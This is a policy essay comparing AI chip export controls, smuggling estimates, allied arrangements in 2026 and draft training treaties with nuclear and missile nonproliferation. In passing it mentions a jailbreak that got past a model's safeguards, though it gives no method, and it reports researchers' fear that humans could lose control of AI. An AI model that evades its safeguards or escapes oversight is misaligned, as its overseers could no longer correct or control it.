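Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime presume against exporting any missile that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Argentina gave up such a missile, the Condor II, in the early 1990s under American pressure. But North Korea obtained Soviet-designed Scuds from Egypt, learned to copy them and sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan, among others. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, calls this "secondary proliferation" and finds that the traditional tools had little effect on it, although they sometimes slowed a programme or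 made it more expensive.

A supply control regime of this kind works until one of the states it excludes learns to make the product and starts exporting it. Something similar has happened with AI models. The United States has tried to keep the best chips from Chinese companies, but those companies now publish models that Iran and North Korea can download.

The Proliferation Security Initiative grew out of a failed attempt to stop an arms shipment in December 2002. Spanish forces boarded a North Korean freighter carrying Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States had to let it go because no law forbade the sale. The following year, eleven governments agreed to prepare for such cases by reviewing their laws, sharing intelligence and practising interceptions together. Participation is voluntary, and the initiative has no headquarters or staff.

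The Proliferation Security Initiative's most famous success came in October 2003, when Germany and Italy diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes two months later. American officials credited the initiative with the diversion, though others who had worked on the case said it was a separate operation. Nobody outside government can judge the initiative's record since then, because participants keep most interceptions secret. Intercepting cargo is also much better suited to chips than to model weights, which can be sent over the internet.

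### Wassenaar and intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control hacking tools, in response to reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or command "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers objected that the wording covered much of their work. Someone who finds a flaw often has to write working attack code to prove it is serious. Sending that code to a foreign software maker could count as an export, and so could showing it to a colleague of another nationality in the same office. If each case needed a licence, the flaw would stay unfixed while officials reviewed the application. In 2015, before the United States had applied the control, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking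 contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty.

The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in 2015, received hundreds of mostly hostile comments and went back to renegotiate the agreement. In 2017 the agreement's members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The US rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The control had some effect on the spyware trade. Italy, for example, withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But licensing stops only the sales that a government wants to stop. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed NSO Group's exports, and NSO's customers used its Pegasus spyware against journalists. The researchers' objection also applies to AI models that find software flaws, because defenders need this ability too, and need it quickly.

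### Why the statistics disagree

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies of the treaty and reports that their results vary. Studies of supplier behaviour are more consistent. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme, and Matthew Kroenig found that those receiving sensitive help, such as enrichment technology, were more likely to get a bomb. Both findings suggest that restraint by suppliers matters.

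They don't prove it, however, because suppliers choose their customers. If France helps a country that already wants a bomb and the country then builds one, the help may have made the difference, or the country might have built it anyway. The treaty's effect is also hard to isolate, because governments that don't want nuclear weapons have the least reason to stay out. Nearly every country has joined, which leaves few outsiders to compare members with, and only ten countries have ever built a bomb. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection in 2016 and concluded that the treaty had reduced proliferation, but no correction can make up for having so few cases to compare.

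Sanctions appear to have a worse record. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, combined 14 datasets covering 1945 to 2012 into more than 8,000 observations, each of one country in one year. She found that the most common coercive tactics risked encouraging proliferation more than they encouraged states to reverse it. The signal a policy sent about the target's security mattered most, so she recommends reducing a state's demand for nuclear weapons instead of its capability to build them.

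But studies of this kind can miss sanctions' main effect. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters eight, and the other two go ahead and are sanctioned. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find two failures and no successes, although the policy stopped eight programmes. The political scientist Nicholas Miller has made this argument about the nonproliferation sanctions that the United States has used since the 1970s. The argument offers little reassurance about North Korea, which the threat of sanctions did not deter.

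Analysts also disagree about how much a determined state needs foreign suppliers. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports R. Scott Kemp's view that policymakers rely too heavily on restricting access to technology. He calls it "misguided" to believe that all but a few advanced countries need imports to develop nuclear arms. If he is right, the small number of nuclear states owes more to governments not wanting the bomb than to exporters refusing to help. That source of restraint would be weaker for AI, which nearly every government wants.

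### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of American equipment for making them. The equipment restrictions would have achieved little alone, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon sell other essential tools. American toolmakers complained that they had lost their Chinese customers while foreign competitors kept theirs.

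The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machine to China in 2019, in response to American lobbying. Washington now wanted older machines covered too. It could back its arguments with a threat, because it claims authority over foreign products that rely on American technology, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from July and the Netherlands followed in September, though neither country's rules named China.

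Only three governments were involved, all of them close partners, yet the last imposed its controls eleven months after the first. Chinese chipmakers used the delay, and the remaining gaps in the controls, to stock up on machines. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024.

### Washington's changes of policy

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing slightly weaker chips for China. The United States barred those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, but relented in July. By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying it.

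In December 2025 President Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) reports that it is almost six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* explains. Sales of newer chips remained prohibited.

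Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions on H200 exports to China. Exports could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The US government also charged a 25% tariff. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American policy institute IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

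Deliveries were far slower than approvals. In February, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that ten approved buyers had still received nothing, partly because the Chinese government had advised them to hold back. In July, the under secretary in charge of export controls said there had been "very few shipments", according to the South China Morning Post.

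The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public in November the applications from Nvidia and AMD to sell 3.4 million chips. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that 879,868 had been approved by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed to sell through companies that might be fronts for smugglers. Nvidia, which had stopped its shipments by then, replied that these "limited shipments" were legal and authorised.

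Estimates of how many H200s have left the United States' control differ widely. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to late October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. But CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed sources who say about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, which would be worth $18 billion at the same price. Perhaps buyers have not yet paid for most of them, or the sources are wrong. Several large Chinese internet companies seem to have obtained about 10,000 each.

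### The rule on rented chips

While the US repeatedly reversed its rules on sales, Chinese companies could rent the banned chips abroad. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether this covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that renting to Chinese companies was illegal all along, a position that surprised lawyers.

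On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies getting round the export controls through data centres in third countries. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), there are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The rule also requires licences for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

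The rule's threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. With that many chips, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take more than two years, and one the size of Grok 4's would take about 53 years. But 750 chips could run more than 40 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once. The rule is therefore well designed to stop Chinese companies from training large models abroad, but it does little to stop a front company from running a downloaded one. Separate sanctions forbid this when the front company is acting for Iran or North Korea, but they can be enforced only if someone identifies the customer.

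The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export chips almost anywhere. The government had never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the cancellation also removed an export control on model weights. That control covered only unpublished weights, so it would not have affected Chinese open models, but it was the only part of the chip rules aimed directly at the weights, which are what a thief would want.

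### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Analysts calculate H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's maximum speed by an H100's (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*), so one newer chip may count as two or more.

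Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled to China from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations might be false and some shipments might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, so each detected chip could represent between 1.25 and ten smuggled chips.

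At the Chinese end, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and then allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, and the published estimate combines the two.

Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may be in China, but nobody has proved it.

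| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of each group's central estimate, in H100-equivalents, with its 90% range. The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they draw on the same work. ChinaTalk started from a 2024 figure from the think tank CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Some of CNAS's evidence was thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was probably unreliable.

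Sources independent of dealers' claims provide better evidence. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records show China importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably arrive, including direct purchases by universities. The Financial Times found from sales contracts and company documents that $1 billion worth of chips had entered China in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Whatever the exact total, all of this would be very hard to explain without large-scale smuggling.

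### The leak and the frontier run

Training Grok 4, the benchmark for a leading model of mid-2025, would take about 145,000 H100 chips running for a hundred days. By Epoch AI's central estimate, there are enough leaked chips for four such training runs at once. Its low estimate would allow two and its high estimate eleven.

No single developer has had all those chips, though. Dealers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described a single order of 2,000. Chips scattered among hundreds of buyers cannot train one large model together, so the controls may have done more to prevent large clusters than the total suggests. But if prosecutors and reporters are right, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involved enough chips to supply a large cluster.

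By May, Washington had approved the export of about 880,000 H200 chips to China. An H200 does as many operations a second as an H100 and has more memory, so these chips would add more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years. Beijing's reluctance to let them in is mostly what prevented this.

The controls are much less reassuring about the isolated states, which would need only a small fraction of the chips estimated to leak into China. Less than 1% of them would be enough to complete a GPT-4-sized training run in a hundred days, and sixteen chips, or about one in 40,000, would be enough to run a trillion-parameter model. Smuggling chips into North Korea is harder than smuggling them into China, where selling restricted chips isn't illegal and thousands of companies want them. But a buyer who needs only sixteen can get them from a Chinese dealer, and no export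 control has ever been tight enough to stop a purchase that small.

### Delay or self-reliance

People who think the controls have delayed Chinese AI can point to the price of Nvidia servers in China. At the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Buyers would not pay that if Chinese chips were as good. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at a Chinese cloud company, told Reuters that the country's leading models still relied on Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

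If Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. China, the world's second-largest economy, would then have had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The opposing view is that the controls pushed China into making its own chips. *Tom's Hardware's The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how Chinese companies worked harder on domestic designs after 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is now good enough for many of them. On this view, American policy gave Huawei a captive market that it could never have won from Nvidia. Some officials in Washington came to agree, and hoped that selling the H200 would slow China's progress towards chip independence. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports a worry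 in China that imports would hold back domestic chipmakers.

In 2026 Beijing rationed H200s and told companies to use Chinese processors for running models, which supports this second reading. A government that only wanted more computing power would have let companies buy H200s freely. But China had aimed to make its own chips since years before 2022, so the controls can't have created that ambition. They probably did more to change the minds of private companies, which had preferred to buy from Nvidia and could no longer count on doing so.

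Both readings can be right, because the controls seem to have limited China's computing power between 2022 and 2026 and may leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. It is much less clear how much they delayed Chinese models. China's open models trail the American frontier by only about four to seven months, but their developers have smuggled chips, rented them abroad and distilled American models. Nobody knows how large the gap would be if they had done none of this, or if the controls had never existed.

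Any delay to Chinese developers also delays the models that Iran and North Korea download. If the controls set China back six months, they gave other countries about six more months before Iran and North Korea could get those models.

### Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

AI chips, like the ingredients of a nuclear bomb, are scarce and hard to make. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, specialised plants to produce. Training a frontier model requires advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company makes most of them using machines from a single Dutch company. This concentration gives chip controls an advantage over nuclear controls, for which the Nuclear Suppliers Group has to coordinate 48 governments. A site with 145,000 chips is also difficult to hide.

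The nuclear comparison is much weaker for the finished model. Nuclear secrets leak too, and investigators found electronic designs for a compact warhead on computers belonging to Swiss members of Khan's network. Whoever had those files, however, still needed the uranium, while someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only two servers to run it. Protecting only the uranium plants would therefore be a sensible nonproliferation policy, but an AI policy that protects only the chip factories leaves out the weights, the most valuable thing to steal.

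Widespread civilian use also makes AI chips harder to track than nuclear reactors. The world has around 440 nuclear power reactors, and inspectors know where they are. Epoch AI's figures imply about 22 million H100-equivalents, most of them doing ordinary commercial work in buildings that no inspector visits. In the Megaspeed case, even the manufacturer could not account for more than a third of one customer's chips.

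The chips and models also belong to private companies with their own interests. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before Trump allowed the H200 sales. The 25% tariff gives the US government a financial interest in the trade too. And AI has no clean equivalent of the NPT's bargain, in which members gave up nuclear weapons but kept civilian nuclear power, because a model that can write a company's software can also attack another's.

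Inspectors would also have less time to react than they do to a secret enrichment programme, which usually takes years. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He proposes the same notice period for leaving an AI treaty, so that the remaining members could respond if a country outside it suddenly acquired enough chips.

The most awkward difference from nuclear controls may be that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI has been falling about threefold a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physical limits keep that figure from falling very far. If the computing power needed kept falling at the same rate, by about 2030 a model as good as Grok 4 could be trained in a hundred days on 750 H100s, the number a foreign data centre may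 now provide without a licence. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold just to deny the same ability, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

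## Allied arrangements of 2026 and proposals to go further

By December 2026 the United States and its allies had several new arrangements for dealing with powerful AI, but no treaty. The legally binding measures were American orders, and the agreements between governments were voluntary.

### What governments agreed in 2026

| Arrangement | Date | Parties | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
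| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | United States | US agencies must devise cyber tests; developers may volunteer their models |
| Order to Anthropic | 12–30 June | US government, Anthropic | Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from two models |
| "Trusted partners" talks | June | G7 | Nothing so far |
| Network of AI security institutes | Since 2024 | Government testing bodies | Nothing; members may test models together |
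| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November | United States and nine others | Signatories resolve to set up working groups |
| US-China dialogue | September onwards | United States, China | Nothing enforceable; the incident channel was not working by mid-November |

Executive Order 14409 created the secret cyber tests and the voluntary 30-day access period for new models. Ten days after signing it, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards.

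The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France a few days later. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use restricted American models to strengthen their cyber defences. They also promised to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and develop common testing standards. A month later, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the trusted partners scheme as a reported initiative.

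Government testing bodies have had an international network since November 2024. No member has to test a particular model or act on another's findings, but the habit of working together is useful. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was published within weeks of the model's release.

The San Francisco Declaration came out of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. The United States signed it with Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure essential to their economic security. They also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control".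 The five proposed working groups include one on AI security and one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". WAM, the UAE's state news agency, reports in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) that participants discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months.

The declaration matters mainly for who signed it. Four of the six countries that dominate the chip supply chain outside China signed, but Taiwan, home of the leading chipmaker, and the Netherlands, home of the leading maker of chipmaking machines, did not. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Singapore and the UAE are trading hubs through which chips can reach other buyers, so their participation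 matters more to a scheme for denying chips than that of another government that already agrees with Washington.

In September the United States also agreed with China to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that a formal dialogue would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Officials discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it was still not operating in mid-November and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials.

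Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying both agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. An understanding about how the United States and China use AI in their own forces may well be valuable, but it does nothing to stop Iran or North Korea from getting a model.

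### What the June order showed about dependence

Anthropic responded to the order of 12 June by shutting down both models worldwide, without advance notice. Companies that sell accounts online often don't know their customers' nationality, which may be why an order against foreigners cut off Americans too. Anthropic disputed the decision. According to Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, the company said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

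The order was meant to keep a dangerous ability from adversaries, but for those eighteen days it also took a defensive tool away from allies, who had no say in the decision and no time to prepare. A security team at a British bank was cut off just as a hacker in Tehran was. The hacker may have been slightly better off, because Chinese open-weight models stayed online and he had no rules against using them.

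European leaders concluded that they should rely less on American AI. At Evian, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, still argued that using the best American models was in both sides' interest. But Bitter notes that AI executives from every G7 country attended the leaders' working session, and reads this as a sign that none of the other six wanted to depend on the United States. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* reports that at the Paris summit in early December, von der Leyen named the United States alongside China as a country that had restricted access to advanced technology. Six European leaders and eight companies pledged there to close the gap with both countries. The French AI developer Mistral and the Dutch toolmaker ASML said they would build computing infrastructure in Europe for training and running advanced models.

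Allies that fear losing access to American models can build their own, which is expensive and slow, or run Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Neither choice helps Washington hold a coalition together, and relying on Chinese models gives allied governments a reason to oppose limits on open weights.

A trusted partners scheme could repair some of the damage if it included published criteria, a notice period and a way to appeal. Without them, the next official in Washington could end a partner's access at will. An emergency might justify an immediate cut-off, but a government could still promise to restore access for vetted defenders first.

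### Warning

Hersman wants the United States to create an AI threat fusion centre, where companies and intelligence agencies would combine what they know. Companies can see how people use their models but often can't identify them, and agencies that may know who works for a foreign weapons programme can't see what those people ask a chatbot. For example, when scientists used Claude for research on dangerous viruses, Anthropic could not establish whether they meant harm, but an agency that knew who funded their institutes might have been able to.

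She thinks the need is greatest in biology. Cyber attacks are common, and defenders already have channels for reporting them. Biological misuse is rare, the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and government and industry have no established way to share it. In June, she writes, they had to make up the rules as they went along. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a similar "federal fusion point", and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants agencies to share intelligence with developers.

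The proposal is good, but not easy to carry out. A centre that let officials read customers' conversations freely would drive away honest users as well as spies, so it would need strict limits on what companies hand over. Many engineers at American AI companies are foreign citizens who can't easily get security clearance. *The Case for the Creation of an AI Threat Fusion Center* (Hersman and Wiley, 2026) also makes clear that the centre would be American, so allies would benefit only if it passed its warnings on to them.

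Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the think tank CNAS, recommends that the State Department hold monthly meetings with a core group of allies to share information about Chinese AI and coordinate their responses. It describes allied coordination at the time as "limited and ad hoc". It also recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June the department had published only three, each weeks or months after the model came out and after its own analysts had finished their work. At least part of the delay was therefore in publishing the results, which is much easier to fix than a shortage of testers.

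Monthly meetings would suit the pace of AI releases. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, allies would meet at least four times between an alarming American release and a downloadable equivalent. Remler also argues that governments should ask what Chinese systems can do, instead of how far they trail American ones. That is the right question for a hospital facing an Iranian hacker with a downloaded model, because the model can do the same damage even if a better one exists in California. Allies should be able to share the answers fairly easily, but agreeing on sanctions against a Chinese developer would be harder because some of their companies rely on its models.

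### Defence

Middle powers, countries with some influence but without the resources of the United States or China, have reason to pool their defences. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger when they work together. Suppose, for example, that ten countries can each search two widely used programs for flaws. Most will choose the same two if they work separately, but if they divide the work they can search twenty, and every country gets all the fixes.

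Ten governments can share the cost of finding a flaw in hospital software, but each has to get its own hospitals to install the patch. Pooling resources therefore helps most with finding flaws, which AI has already made cheaper. A joint fund for replacing old equipment might do more good than another joint laboratory, though it would probably appeal less to ministers.

Ten countries that pool their work on an American model can all lose access to it at once. A shared data centre running the best open-weight model would give them a fallback. That model would be some months out of date, but much better than having none during an attack.

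### Denial

Most proposals to deny rogue states frontier AI would extend existing controls to more countries. The new American rule on rented chips requires licences for shipments to data centres abroad, but officials in the host country can more easily find out who the customers are. Under the San Francisco Declaration, signatories could compare customs records and keep a common list of front companies. A company turned away in Singapore would then probably be turned away in Dubai too.

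The United States has made this cooperation harder to obtain. It published its rule, which requires licences for chips going to Singapore, on the day Singapore signed the declaration. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Security may justify trusting American cloud providers more, since American courts can reach them, but a Singaporean competitor will see the rule as protection for American business.

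The US position is also unsettled. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the limits on chips and remote access were getting tighter, but Trump had suggested that week that China might buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. Partners that give up sales for a common policy will want to know how long it will last.

Better protection for model weights would do more to limit isolated states than tighter chip rules, because no plausible rule will stop North Korea from getting sixteen chips. Allied governments are large customers of the AI companies and could refuse to buy from any that hadn't reached an agreed security level by an agreed date. The governments would have to accept higher prices and perhaps slower releases. This policy wouldn't address models that anyone can download, which only their developers' governments can do much about.

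### A treaty to limit training

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called for binding international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026 (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). By late November 2026, the closest thing to such a rule was the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions, and there is no agreed way to verify it.

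Two months after that call, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the text of a much more ambitious treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI, but they argue that a halt would also reduce the danger from malicious users.

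Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times that many, and training Grok 4 took about five hundred times. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and could use only listed methods, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored building.

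The cluster limit is designed to restrict training. At the speed assumed earlier, sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But they could also run a trillion-parameter model, so a state could keep that many outside any inspection and use them to run a model it had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of dangerous models would require more intrusive measures, and give this as a reason to stop before anyone trains them.

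The treaty would keep the threat from the isolated states from growing, but it wouldn't remove it. That would still help a good deal, because defenders could keep fixing the flaws that today's models can find, and nobody would be allowed to train a better model for attackers to use.

A limit on operations weakens as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model as good as GPT-4 could be trained within the limit less than three years after GPT-4's release, and one as good as Grok 4 less than six years after Grok 4's. The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier models more capable. The drafters recognise that this is its most troubling provision, because officials would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue.

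An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could act only if both agreed, and either country could veto the decisions of a technical body below the council. The head of that body could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The draft is much tougher on outsiders than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Members would have to deny non-members chips and manufacturing equipment that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. They would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop non-members from developing it. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a state held out or cheated,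 members would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project.

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to take part because those left out could catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. That would leave some time to bring in other countries, and it fits the evidence that Iran and North Korea are nowhere near training a frontier model.

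The treaty's drafters concede that the political will for it doesn't exist, that signing it would give up America's lead, and that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They answer the last point by arguing that a race to superintelligence might put even more power in the hands of a few people. That argument is convincing only to readers who think superintelligence is both possible and fairly near. Anyone worried only about rogue states would think the treaty gives up far too much, and would do better with an agreement not to publish the most dangerous weights. The drafters also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would be useful for a smaller agreement too.

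### From chip counts to inspections

Verification would start with finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a large training run can be spread over many buildings. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count its chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. These inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them. A chip's response times to servers around the world could instead be used to verify its location. This would reduce the number of inspections, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

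Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. In compute accounting, a data centre records every job it runs. Inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs on machines that both sides trust, check that the results match, and work out whether enough computing time is unaccounted for to hide a forbidden run.

Inspectors would have little margin for error. Ten thousand H100s running for a hundred days provide a million chip-days. If inspectors could account for 97% of these, the remaining 30,000 chip-days would be enough for about 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit. A power meter alone is unlikely to measure chip use that precisely.

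Scher and Thiergart think one of the more promising alternatives is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could then let a data centre serve customers without having to read its code.

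A 2024 review concluded that the vast majority of the verification methods it covered needed years of development. Human inspectors can replace some of the missing technology, but only if the host accepts a more intrusive visit. The most thorough methods are often the hardest to accept, because governments would want to keep their companies' code, weights and customer data secret from rivals' inspectors.

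*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Verifying projects of that size could give China and the United States some confidence in each other, but it wouldn't reveal whether an Iranian unit was running a downloaded model on two servers.

### What six checks add up to

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The methods that depend on people could be ready sooner. The technical ones need much more research, because states could probably get round them as they stand.

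If each of the six checks had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and the checks were fully independent, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Together they would catch the violation about 95% of the time. The 40% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

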